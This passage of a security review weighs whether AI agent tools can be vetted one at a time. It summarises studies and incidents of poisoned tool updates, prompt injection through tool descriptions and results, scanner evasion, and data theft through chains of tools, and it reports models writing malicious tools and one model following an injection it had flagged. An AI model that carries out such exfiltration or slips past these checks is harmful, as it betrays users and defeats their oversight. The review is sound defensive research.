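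A study could settle the matter by tracking tools from the date organisations approved them. It would save each server's full tool list every day, using an ordinary employee's login, and repeat a set of safe requests to detect changes in behaviour. Assessors would then judge whether each change had made any of the original findings false. The study would report the time from approval to the first change that did, separately for local and remote tools.

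The study wouldn't have to be enormous. If 10 out of 1,000 independently chosen tools had such a change within three months, the true rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%. Tools on the same server tend to change together, so for that precision the study would need more than 1,000 tools, or one tool from each of 1,000 servers.

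## Can review recognise a harmful tool?

A team that notices every change still has to decide which changes are harmful, and the first two views both depend on that decision. Nearly all the evidence on how well people and programs make this decision dates from 2026, and most of it concerns code that runs on the user's own machine.

### An approved tool that turns harmful

Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, tested what happens when a tool passes review and then changes. They wrote a small tool that tidies up text, had an agent adopt it, and then replaced it with an update. The updated tool had the same name, description and input format, and it still tidied the text correctly. During each call it also did one of three things that the user hadn't asked for:

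- it read a file of fake login details and sent the contents to a server that the researchers controlled;
- it placed an order through a test service;
- it overwrote a research note, changing the note's status from "retained" to "altered".

The researchers tried this in seven agent frameworks (the software that runs the model and its tools): Google's Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. They ran five rounds of 20 tasks for every combination of framework and goal. They counted an attack as successful only if the receiving server, the ordering service or the note itself showed the effect, regardless of what the agent reported. They scored the user's own task separately.

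Across all of Kan and colleagues' experiments, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time on average, and the agents completed 95.9% of the normal tasks. For the main experiment, which used one model and the text-tidying tool, they report 100% attack success and 99.6% of normal tasks completed, though their results for each framework imply that the attack failed in two of 2,100 tasks. The overall average is lower because it includes other models and two other tools. One of those tools computes statistics from tables, and the model sometimes gave it a badly formatted table. The tool then stopped before doing either the user's job or the attacker's, so these failures don't show that anything resisted the attack.

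The researchers compared this with an update that relied on prompt injection. Its new description asked the model to make an extra call, so the attack worked only if the model complied. It succeeded in 20.2% of tasks, the highest rate among the alternatives they tried. The same model made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code but in none in OpenCode. The 20.2% slightly understates the harm because it counts the note as altered only if the replacement text was exactly right. Counting any overwriting of the note raises the figure to about 29.5%.

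The near-perfect score for the main attack is not very surprising, because a program that contains a command to send a file will send it when it runs, and the model has no control over this. The more useful finding is that in all seven frameworks, the new code could run under the permission given to the old code.

### Why the permission survived

The frameworks tied permissions to the tool's identity, not its code. After the update arrived by ordinary means, such as a restarted server, a reloaded plugin or a new connection, each framework matched the tool by name and kept the permissions saved for that name. This fits what Ameur and colleagues found for changed input formats.

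Some of the frameworks ask the user to confirm individual calls, and the researchers' test program answered yes. A real person might have refused, but would have had no reason to, because they would have seen a request to tidy some text, with the same tool name and the same kind of input as the day before. A more important limitation is that the study doesn't show how exposed a fresh installation of each product is, because the researchers chose the permission settings and didn't always use the factory defaults.

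The order of submission also mattered. The researchers had added a check, not included in the frameworks, in which a language model reads a tool's code before first use. When they submitted the harmful version first, the check blocked it in all 105 rounds. When they submitted the harmless version first, the check approved it and, by design, did not run on the later harmful update.

Suppose the security team reads the code of the staff assistant's folder writer on Monday and approves it. On Thursday an update makes the tool also send each saved file to an outside address. The assistant still has three tools with the same descriptions, the files still appear in the right folder, and the team's report still says that no tool can send data outside the company.

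Kan and colleagues conclude that an approval should apply to the exact code that somebody examined, including its libraries. This pinning, as in the first view, would have blocked all of their attacks and all legitimate updates until somebody reviewed the new version, so they also tested how well that review might work.

### Reviewing the update

Three kinds of check were tried on updates: code review by a language model, a measure of how much the file had changed, and test runs in isolation.

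| Check | Harmful updates caught | Legitimate versions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code review, readable code | 98.3% of reviews | 0 of 100 |
| File similarity, strict threshold | 3 of 3 | 22 of 40 |
| File similarity, lenient threshold | 1 of 3 | 0 of 40 |
| Isolated test runs | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The code review used a component of Cisco's MCP Scanner. When the researchers disguised the harmful code, the reviewer rejected only 6.7% of the updates and 85.0% of the attacks succeeded.

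Even the 98.3% needs some care, because it comes from 60 reviews of essentially three harmful programs, one for each goal, and the original file was only 808 bytes long. A reviewer would probably find it harder to spot the same few lines in a server with thousands. The result also depends on how much of the file the reviewer reads. When the researchers showed the reviewer only 2,000 characters of each program, which left out the harmful part, it approved all 15 readable harmful versions that it had mostly blocked before. An assessor relying on such a scanner should find out whether it has a length limit.

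The similarity check gives each file a digest that changes only slightly when the file changes slightly, and blocks an update if the distance between the old and new digests reaches a threshold. The three harmful updates had distances of 145, 156 and 233 from the original. Twenty legitimate updates that added features had distances from 173 to 221, so any threshold that admitted them all would also have admitted two of the attacks. The researchers also took 18 real past changes from the servers of Amazon's cloud business and GitHub, and one was so large that a threshold admitting it would have admitted all three attacks. Two harmful changes that they made to real servers had distances of only 3 and 9. The size of a change is evidently a poor guide to whether it is harmful.

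Isolated test runs did best. A program runs the tool in a sandbox, gives it a normal task, and raises an alert if the tool does something outside its declared function. This check worked on disguised code too, because the program observes what the code does. But a test run reveals only what happens during that run. The researchers made one version that misbehaved only on certain inputs, which the test missed unless it happened to use one of them. Another version behaved well in all ten test runs, then did harm in all ten ordinary runs. Code review blocked the readable form of that version, in a single trial, so the two checks may cover some of each other's gaps.

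A long test run took 113 seconds on average and cost about $0.007 in model fees. Kan and colleagues consider this costly for repeated checks, but that seems too pessimistic. Twenty popular servers with a combined 1.3 releases a day would need about two and a half minutes of testing a day at one run per release. A team could test each update a hundred times with different inputs for about 70 cents per update, although that would take three hours if the runs were done one after another. Extra runs would help catch the tool that reacts to certain inputs, but not the one that detects the sandbox.

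### Scanners that respond to the wrong thing

The researchers also tested two scanners for packaged skills on the three harmful updates and 20 legitimate ones, each in readable and disguised form. SkillFortify rejected every readable package and accepted every disguised one, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector did the reverse, so neither could tell harmful packages from legitimate ones.

SkillFortify would have received a perfect score if it had been tested only on readable malware. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate on harmless tools, and vendors don't always report both.

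Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, measured both on a much larger scale. They had language models write harmful tools with 13 kinds of behaviour, such as sending files out, misusing passwords, deleting data and tying up the processor. A second program ran each tool to confirm that it worked and compared its structure with earlier ones to avoid near-copies. This produced 1,300 harmful tools. The researchers then inserted the harmful code into 5,727 real tools from public catalogues. They tried 130 of these by hand, and all kept their normal function. Another 4,846 real tools, from 1,147 code repositories, made up the harmless group.

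Making each harmful tool with a commercial model such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 cost between one and four cents, and the models' safety training didn't prevent it. An attacker whose first tool fails a review can therefore afford to try many others.

The researchers ran six scanners on the collection. VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs, Bandit and Semgrep look for suspicious patterns in source code, and the other three are specifically for agent tools. Averaged over the 13 behaviours, and over all the harmless repositories, the results were:

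| Scanner | Missed: harmful code alone | Missed: harmful code in a real tool | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Most scanners did better when the harmful code was inside a real tool. Hu and colleagues suggest that this improvement is partly illusory, since a scanner that flags most real tools will also flag most of those with harmful code added. Two of the researchers read 200 of the flagged harmless tools and found nothing openly malicious, so most of the alarms seem to be false.

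The six scanners together had an accuracy of 81.4% in the study. A program that labelled everything harmful would have scored higher, because 86% of the test items were harmful.

In a real catalogue, harmful tools are presumably much rarer. If a share π of the tools is harmful, and a scanner flags a share *s* of the harmful tools and *f* of the harmless ones, the share of its flags that are correct is

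π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

Suppose one tool in a hundred is harmful. Using all six scanners, *s* is 0.92 and *f* is 0.66, so only about 1.4% of the flags would be correct, and a reviewer would have to look into roughly 70 tools to find one harmful one. With Cisco's scanner alone, *s* is 0.37 and *f* is 0.006, so about 38% of the flags would be correct, but it would miss nearly two-thirds of the harmful tools. (Kraishan's registry scanner had a precision of 0.56, though it was looking for security weaknesses and not for malice.)

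The results for Cisco's scanner also help explain why this study's results are so much worse than the 98.3% that Kan and colleagues report for code review. On harmful code by itself, the scanner missed at most 7% of the tools that sent data or files out, misused a password or downloaded a program, but at least 91% of the tools in each of the other nine groups. Sending login details to a stranger's server, one of the three goals in the update study, is the kind of behaviour it detects. The update study also used a different language model to read the code, and perhaps a later version of the scanner.

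Some of the misses are understandable. One group of test tools deletes a log file, another adds a row to a database, and another uses the processor heavily for more than five seconds. Legitimate tools also do these things, and whether they are harmful depends on what the user wanted, which isn't in the code. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest comparing what the code does with the tool's description. That should help with a text-tidying tool that sends files, but less with an email tool, which is meant to send data to other people.

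### postmark-mcp

The best-known real case involved `postmark-mcp`, a tool server for use with Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. Somebody published it on npm in September 2025. Koi, which sells software for vetting packages, found that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address belonging to the developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms that the package turned malicious in that version.

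Version 1.0.15 was harmless, so a code reviewer would have found nothing wrong. Even the line added later might have passed, since many email tools can copy messages to another address. But a reviewer who checked the publisher with a single message to Postmark would have exposed the impostor, because the company had no connection with the package and hadn't published its own server on npm.

Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the first publication to 15 September and the harmful version to two days later. If those dates are right, all 15 clean versions came out within two days, so people didn't have the long period, possibly months, that Koi describes to come to trust the tool. A company that waits a couple of months before approving a new server would then never have installed any of those versions.

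The damage is much less certain than the mechanism. Koi gives 1,500 downloads a week, guesses that 20% of those were in active use, treats them as 300 organisations, and estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. Nothing supports the 20%, and automated builds inflate download counts. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives 1,643 downloads in total, which is compatible with a package that was public for little more than a week. Some of those downloads must have been of clean versions. None of these accounts includes a count of stolen emails or the name of a victim.

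Koi also says its own software flagged the update automatically. That would support reviewing each update, but Koi sells the review. The public malware record appeared on 26 September, nine days after the harmful release.

### A skill that passed its scans

In the second case, nobody had to change the tool. AIR, the security company that disclosed the flaw in pinned plugins, built a test skill called `brand-landingpage`. The skill helped people design a web page with Stitch, a Google product, and told the agent to install Stitch software by following the instructions at `stitch-design.ai`, which AIR owned.

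According to The Hacker News (2026), the address at first led to Google's genuine instructions. AIR submitted the skill to a collection with about 36,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page at that address with instructions for the agent to download and run a script, which sent AIR only the user's email address.

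A surviving scan record for the skill, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), gave the result as "Pass" and the risk level as "SAFE" on 2 May 2026. The scanner detected that the skill runs commands, installs outside software and could be open to prompt injection, but classified none of this as a problem. For most skills, that would have been correct. An earlier Gen Agent Trust Hub record, for a skill of the same name, misidentified `stitch-design.ai` as the vendor's own domain. Checking who had registered that domain would have been more useful than any analysis of the skill's files.

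Pinning the skill wouldn't have helped either, because its files never changed, so every hash would still have matched. An assessor has to treat a linked page as part of the skill, which means either saving and hashing a copy or refusing skills that fetch instructions from elsewhere. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's documentation already warns about such skills.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. It counted the email addresses that came back, so if the number is right, it counts agents that ran the script, not just downloads. This makes it the most direct measure of the three cases. But only AIR has seen the data, and it has a marketplace to promote. The test was designed to be harmless, so it shows that the route works but is not evidence of damage.

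The security firm Trail of Bits had reached the same basic result three weeks before AIR, getting past Cisco's scanner, the detector on the skill marketplace ClawHub, and all three scanners on the registry skills.sh. It pointed out that a scanner judges one fixed package, which an attacker can keep adjusting until it passes. Scanners also disagree with each other. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the skills that any of them had flagged.

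### The cloned Paperclip skills

The third case was a real attack. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker copied the whole repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, in July 2026 and published the copy under a nearly identical name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, with files identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker changed the setup guide that the skills refer to. An agent that followed the new guide would run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys and sent what it found to the attacker.

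The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. The harmful instruction was in a secondary guide that an agent would open only when it needed to install Paperclip, so a reviewer who read just the main files would have missed it. Several skills linked to another skill, which linked to the guide.

The same attacker also put the password-stealing program into two Python packages. Other researchers reported the first within two hours and the second within one. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned harmful, and for much of that time they were on the registry's trending list. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Python packages contained the harmful program itself and the skills only told the agent where to get it. Still, it suggests that part of the problem is how little anyone watches skill registries, while people who look for malware in Python packages have had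 years to build their systems.

By 2 August skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installations for this family of skills. Zenity Labs says that these aren't separate users and that nobody knows how many victims there were. Individual skills displayed close to 300,000 each, so if people tended to install the whole family together, the number of separate installations would be nearer 300,000. The counter also includes installations from before 11 July, when the files were clean. On the first day it already showed 2,264 installations for one skill, from an organisation that was three days old, so some of the installations may not have been made by people. Zenity ran the skills on its own machines and confirmed that they collected credentials.

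| Case | What the figure counts | Figure | Who supplied it | Harm established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `postmark-mcp` | Downloads | 1,500 a week, or 1,643 in all | Koi (a vendor); ThaiCERT | The code copied emails; nobody has published a count |
| AIR's test skill | Agents that ran the script | About 26,000 | AIR (a vendor) | None, by design |
| Paperclip copies | Displayed installations, with repeats | Over 1.7 million | skills.sh, through Zenity (a vendor) | Theft of credentials on test machines; number of victims unknown |

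Zenity found the skills by running large numbers of them in isolation. In early August, Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills this way and launched a scanning service based on the method. It therefore has the same kind of stake in its findings as the others, but Vercel and GitHub did remove the Paperclip copies within 12 hours of its report.

Review does find a lot of crude malware. In early 2026 Koi reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, and later 824 among more than 10,700. If those counts are right, between 8% and 12% of that marketplace was harmful, far more than the one in a hundred assumed above, so a scanner's flags would be correct more often there. But when Snyk, another security company, published its own audit of the site, eight of the malicious skills it had confirmed were still available.

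### What a team can rely on

Review is probably dependable in one fairly common situation, when a package runs locally, its source is readable, and the harmful part does something blatant, such as sending passwords to a stranger. A language model that reads the whole file will usually detect this, and a test run will usually reveal it too. The team has to repeat both checks for every update. It should also check who the publisher is, which would have exposed `postmark-mcp` and the Paperclip copies while their code was still clean.

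A company can also block some of the harmful tools that review still misses by rejecting code its reviewers can't read and skills that depend on pages somebody else can edit. This would block honest developers too, some of whom disguise their code to protect it from copying. Nobody seems to have measured how many agent tools do that, so the effect on legitimate tools is unknown. It would probably be small for the staff assistant, which has three narrow tools.

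Other misses are harder to deal with. A tool may behave well whenever somebody tests it, or do something harmful only because of who receives the result. If the tool runs on a remote server, reviewers can't see its code. In these cases a team has to assume the tool may be harmful and limit what it can reach, as the fourth view proposes.

### A test that would settle it

Existing studies may understate how well review can work, because the scanners are new and the studies mostly tested one check at a time, whereas a company would combine checks and have a person look at the doubtful cases. The studies may also overstate how well it works, because most of the attackers never got to see a verdict and try again. No existing study addresses both limitations.

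A better test would start with real tools and their update histories. An independent team would add harmful changes to a small share of the updates, perhaps one in a hundred, and could try each one a fixed number of times against a copy of the scanners before submitting it. Reviewers wouldn't know which updates had been altered. They would use code review, isolated runs, publisher checks and human judgement, as a careful company would. After approval, the team could change any page that an approved tool links to. The study would report the share of harmful updates that got through, the share of honest updates that reviewers rejected or delayed, and the hours of work.

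The study needs many harmful updates to show that reviewers rarely miss them. If reviewers caught 30 out of 30, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%, even if all 30 were independent. To show with the usual 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 1%, the study would need about 300 different harmful updates and no misses. If one update in a hundred were harmful, that would mean 30,000 updates in total, too many for people to read in full, so the study might have to use a higher share of harmful updates and correct for it afterwards.

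False alarms also have to be rare. A team with 20 popular servers gets about 40 updates a month. If reviewers wrongly stop 5% of them, most teams could handle the two false alarms a month. At 55%, the strict similarity threshold's false alarm rate, there would be about 22 a month, and people will start approving updates without reading them.

If reviewers missed very few harmful updates even under these conditions, the first two views would be enough for most local tools. If determined attackers regularly got harmful updates approved, an approval would mean only that nobody had found anything wrong yet, and an assessor shouldn't base a finding on it. For remote servers, the test could include only the isolated runs and the publisher checks.

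## Can tools be assessed one at a time?

Assessing tools one at a time could miss attacks even if reviewers caught every harmful tool, because the agent puts all the descriptions and results into one context and uses the tools together. One tool can therefore change how the agent uses another. Its description may contain instructions about other tools. It may also work as intended but return text written by an outsider that leads the model to read private data with a second tool and send it out with a third.

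### The WhatsApp demonstration

The best-known example of a description that interferes with another tool is the WhatsApp attack from Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), which the NSA cites. The user's agent was connected to a trusted server that could read and send WhatsApp messages, and to an attacker's server that offered a "fact of the day". After the user approved a harmless description, the attacker's server replaced it with one containing instructions to send every WhatsApp message to another phone number and include the user's earlier chats. The agent, running in the code editor Cursor, followed the instructions.

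Sandboxing the fact tool would have made no difference, because the agent never had to call it. The trusted server sent the stolen chats, using access that the user had given it. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but a long run of spaces had pushed the chats out of view.

A careful review of single tools could still have caught this, because a fact tool has no reason to mention WhatsApp. Invariant Labs then tried an attack without a hostile server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. No tool or description had changed. This attack was slightly harder to get working, perhaps because models give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. Invariant Labs reported no success rate for either attack, so the experiments show only that both were possible in April 2025.

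Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that keeping servers apart doesn't stop one from affecting another, because a server can send the model instructions to use another server's tools. A data-flow diagram that shows no arrow between two servers is therefore wrong if both feed the same model.

### Poisoned descriptions in controlled tests

In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the AgentDojo benchmark to test tool descriptions that steer the model's use of other tools. They added instructions to about 40% of the tools, mostly rarely used ones, telling the model to call a sensitive tool first, such as the one that sends money. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 10.3% of tasks, and in 19.6% when they poisoned the most important tools and added a lookalike of the target tool. Most of the other models they tried did worse. These are old models,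 though, and an employee who connects one bad server would usually poison far less than 40% of the tools.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran a much larger test in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They connected each agent to a legitimate server, with five tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious one. They tried 45 attack scenarios with 18 models, in eleven agent frameworks and in one set-up without a framework. The attack succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 combinations that gave a usable result.

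That figure includes many kinds of attack, not only those in which one tool influences another. In 1,067 of the successes, the model sent the data to one of the hostile server's own tools. Requests to the address that stood in for the attacker's give a stricter count, because only the honest server's web tools could reach it. That address received requests in 742 combinations (8.1% of the total), and in 255 of them (2.8% of the total) the request contained the planted secret. The 8.1% is probably a minimum, since in another 290 cases the model read the secret file but sent nothing.

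None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for instructions. Nine of the twelve set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI, one of the exceptions, had a rate of 16.6%. It refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. Checking for duplicate names requires looking at more than one tool.

The similar averages hide larger differences. Llama 4 Maverick's success rates varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine set-ups. Kan and colleagues found an even bigger gap between Claude Code and OpenCode. An assessor should therefore test the model and framework that the company will use.

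Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, which rejected them all. Microsoft replied that its documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the framework Haystack, expects users to vet outside servers as they would any other outside service. Both companies assume that vetting each server is enough.

A scanner can't easily pick out the bad descriptions either. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, which looks for suspicious wording, caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine mentioned a related tool for a good reason, such as to say which one to use instead. A rule against mentioning *another server's* tools would probably cause fewer false alarms, but an attacker can get around it by writing "any message you send" instead of naming a tool.

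### Tools that appear during a session

WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to an agent, and the set of tools can change while the agent works. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertisement. They gave three models four tasks: saving an article, emailing a sales report, paying for a shopping cart and updating a graphics driver. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a hostile tool and task data reached the attacker.

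| What the script did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a real tool's name before the real tool loaded | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Replaced a real tool | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Added a tool described as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Buried that instruction in a 1,203-word description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |
| Added a tool with a neutral name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |

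The third row is arguably the most worrying, because the user usually gets the finished report and has no reason to look further. Tasks mostly failed in the first two rows because the fake tools didn't return what the next step needed, which a better-prepared attacker could fix.

The evidence that tools can be swapped mid-session is weaker than the table suggests. In a separate timing test, replacing a real tool worked every time when the script did it before the agent started, but never worked at any of three later points. This seems inconsistent with the main experiment, where the replacement supposedly came after the agent had begun. Added tools did work later. The "required step" attack succeeded 82% of the time before the agent had seen anything sensitive, 62% afterwards, and 28% just before the last action.

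The effect of a read-only label is also unclear. A hostile tool with that label and no instructions succeeded 87% of the time in one test and 6% in another. The tool in the first test was named `audit_logger`, and Lee and colleagues found that official-sounding names like this attract calls even when the description is neutral.

Two simple defences stopped every attack. One tied each tool's name to the origin that registered it, and the other restricted what data an outside script's tools could receive. The models still made the call in most attempts, but the data didn't leak. However, Lee and colleagues simulated the origin check outside the browser. In a real browser, a script that a page loads from an advertiser normally runs with the page's origin, so the browser would have to record which script registered each tool.

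### Chains of honest tools

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied the attack that needs no hostile server. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public servers and looked for three abilities: fetching text that outsiders can write, reading private data, and sending data out. A language model sorted the tools by description, the researchers ran the candidates, and three people checked the results. They confirmed at least one ability in 1,062 tools (8.7%) and all three in only two.

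They then built ten chains of three tools. Nine randomly combined popular tools from different servers, and the tenth used a single server for Microsoft 365. In each trial, a user asked Cursor to fetch something, and the returned text contained instructions to read private data and send it away. Nine of the ten chains worked at least once in ten trials, and 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The chain that never worked joined a web scraper, a work planner and a music catalogue, which suggests that models are less likely to combine unrelated tools. The researchers had turned off confirmation prompts, so these results apply to agents that run unattended.

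The Microsoft 365 chain worked three times out of ten. Like the second WhatsApp attack, it needed only one server, so a reviewer who considers all of a server's tools together could have predicted it but would have missed the other chains.

The census also allows a rough estimate of how quickly the danger grows with the number of servers. Of the 1,360 servers, 128 could fetch outside text (*F*), 155 could read private data (*R*) and 96 could send data out (*S*). Suppose somebody picks *n* servers at random, and write *q* for the share of servers that have none of the abilities in its subscript. The chance that the set has all three abilities is

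1 − (*q*_F^*n* + *q*_R^*n* + *q*_S^*n*) + (*q*_FR^*n* + *q*_FS^*n* + *q*_RS^*n*) − *q*_FRS^*n*.

This comes to about 5% for five servers, 21% for ten and 60% for twenty. Only two of the 1,360 servers have all three abilities alone, so reviewing servers one at a time would pass nearly every member of these sets.

People don't choose servers at random. But the true figures may well be higher, because many agents can read files and web pages without a server, and about 30% of the servers required accounts the researchers couldn't easily get.

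### Other counts of dangerous combinations

*1.384 herramientas MCP analizadas* (Blanco, 2026) reports a newer count from a scan of 28 Python servers on 20 October 2026, first published on the developer site dev.to. Of 1,384 tools, 239 were "sources", which bring in outside content, and 384 were "sinks", which have real effects, such as running a command or sending a message. Three servers registered their tools in a way that the scanner couldn't read. Of the other 25, 14 had both sources and sinks.

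The scan also found 59 tools that were both source and sink, which is probably an overcount. It classified tools by their names and inputs. A tool named "search" counted as a source and a tool with an input named "query" counted as a sink, so an ordinary search tool could be both. Zhao and colleagues tested tools by running them and found only six in 12,230 that could both fetch outside text and send data out, though their definition of sending was narrower. The October scan also didn't check whether any tool reads private data, so a server with a source and a sink may not be able to leak anything.

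In March 2026 the makers of munio, an open-source scanner, reported that about 350 of 763 public servers (46%) had tools that are safe individually but combine into a dangerous path. This is close to the October share, but the two scanners use different rules and neither count involved actual attacks.

On public servers, hostile tool descriptions seem much rarer than benign tools that are unsafe in combination. *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It* (northecho, 2026) reports a scan that found no hostile descriptions, which is consistent with Kraishan's result.

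All of these counts describe servers that people could install. Nobody has published a count of the combinations in agents that people actually use.

### Drawing the set as a graph

Invariant Labs (2025) proposed toxic flow analysis, a way to review a set of tools together. Each tool is a point in a graph, with labels for how far to trust its output, how sensitive its data is, and whether it can send data out. An arrow from tool *a* to tool *b* means that *a*'s output can influence a call to *b*. A program then looks for routes that start at an untrusted source, pass through private data and end at a tool that can send data out. It scores these routes so a person can start with the worst.

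For the staff assistant, the program would find the route from the travel server through the document search and back if it allows routes that use the same tool twice.

If all the tools share one context, every tool has an arrow to every other. The graph then adds little to the three-property rule, because any set with a source, a private reader and a sink contains a bad route. The graph becomes useful once something removes arrows, such as a second context or a rule that forbids calling a particular tool after some other tool. The assessor can then work out which arrows to cut so that no bad route remains. For the staff assistant, cutting the arrow from the travel server to the document search stops a hotel review from causing the assistant to fetch a contract, but it doesn't protect a contract that the model has already read.

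The WhatsApp case requires another kind of arrow, because every server whose description an outsider writes is an untrusted source as soon as the agent loads it. A program that treats only web and mail tools as sources would have missed the fact-of-the-day server.

Wrong labels also produce wrong graphs. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a Slack server that an administrator can restrict to posting in a single private channel. Such a tool can still leak data, though users might reasonably assume it can't. Snyk's *Agent Scan*, a current scanner of this kind, finds servers through the configuration files on a machine and retrieves each server's descriptions, so it depends partly on what suppliers write. Santra and colleagues' ACaM avoids this dependence for local Python tools by reading their code.

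Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's guide to new techniques, calls the method a primary way of finding unsafe data paths but places it under "Assess". That rating seems about right, because the idea is sound but Invariant Labs gave no detection or false-alarm rates when it announced the method.

### When separate contexts restore single review

If two tools never share a context, neither can speak to the model while it is using the other. A company could run each server with its own copy of the model and review each pair of server and copy by itself. Twenty servers would then need 20 reviews instead of 380 ordered pairs. For this to work:

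- each copy has to see only its own server's descriptions and results;
- anything that passes between copies needs a fixed format, such as a date or a price, or a person's approval;
- the copies can't share files, memory or logins that would let text travel another way;
- no single server may have all three abilities, unless something else limits it.

The second condition is harder to meet. If a coordinating model passes free text from the travel copy to the document copy, it restores the arrow between them. Some jobs need free text, such as an employee's request for a hotel that fits the terms of a contract. For those, the company has to review the two servers together.

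Shi and colleagues try to get some of the benefit without splitting the agent permanently. Their defence, Tool-Guard, works as follows:

1. It keeps two lists of tools, with every tool on the first list at the start.
2. At each step it asks the model for the next action twice, once with each list's descriptions.
3. Before running the chosen call, another prompt checks that it fits the user's request and that details such as account numbers come from the request or from earlier results. This check never sees the tool descriptions.
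4. If the call fails, the tool moves to the second list, and the model plans again. The tool is still available, but the descriptions on the first list can no longer influence how the model uses it.

Over five runs, the attack succeeded in 0.8% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 1.5% with GPT-4o. Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. The average time for an office task rose from 6 seconds to nearly 21.

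The check stopped the attacks, and the separate lists keep the agent useful after the check has blocked a call. With the check alone, GPT-4o was no more vulnerable than with both, but its task completion fell from 72.2% to 55.7% normally and from 58.8% to 26.8% under attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash still lost a lot, completing 62% of tasks normally and 38% under attack.

Tool-Guard also seems better suited to hostile descriptions than to chains. Its check accepts details that appeared in earlier results, and in a chain the attacker's address appears in an earlier result, such as a hotel review. The other half of the check might still flag the call as not fitting the request, but the researchers didn't test this.

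### What better models change

Newer models can be much more resistant to attack. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests in July 2026, attacks succeeded in 2 of 465 combinations with Claude Fable 5 and 8 of 530 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 77 of 530 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The success rate against Amazon Nova Pro was 49.7%. But attacks succeeded about twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against its predecessor. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 pointed out the prompt injection and then followed it anyway.

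A model's resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 75 attempts in Zhao and colleagues' tests of a chain of honest tools, but 14.5% of attacks from a hostile server succeeded against it. DeepSeek-R1 failed in 45 of 60 attempts with the chain, but only 3.6% with the hostile server. The set-ups differ in many ways, but a company that picks a model based on one of these tests could badly misjudge its resistance to the other attack.

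Even a better model can't detect some tool substitutions. If a script has taken over the name `send_email`, the model sees only one tool with a plausible description and calls it. Lee and colleagues found that this attack worked every time on both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The browser or the client has to fix it.

The published rates may make good models look safer than they are, because Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on known techniques, which developers may have trained their models to resist. An attacker who can keep rewriting a tool description until it works would probably succeed more often. The rates may also overstate the danger to a company that asks for confirmation before anything leaves its systems.

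To test whether approving tools one at a time is good enough, researchers would need sets of tools from working agents in which every tool had passed a competent review. Attackers would get a fixed number of attempts against each set, using either one changed tool description or text returned by an honest tool. The researchers would run the same attempts with all the tools in one context and with each server's tools in a separate context, counting both the thefts and the ordinary tasks completed. If attacks on current models almost never succeeded in the shared context, most companies could reasonably approve tools one at a time. If attacks succeeded more often, the drop in completed tasks with separate contexts would show how much ordinary work companies would lose by separating servers so they could keep reviewing tools one at a time.
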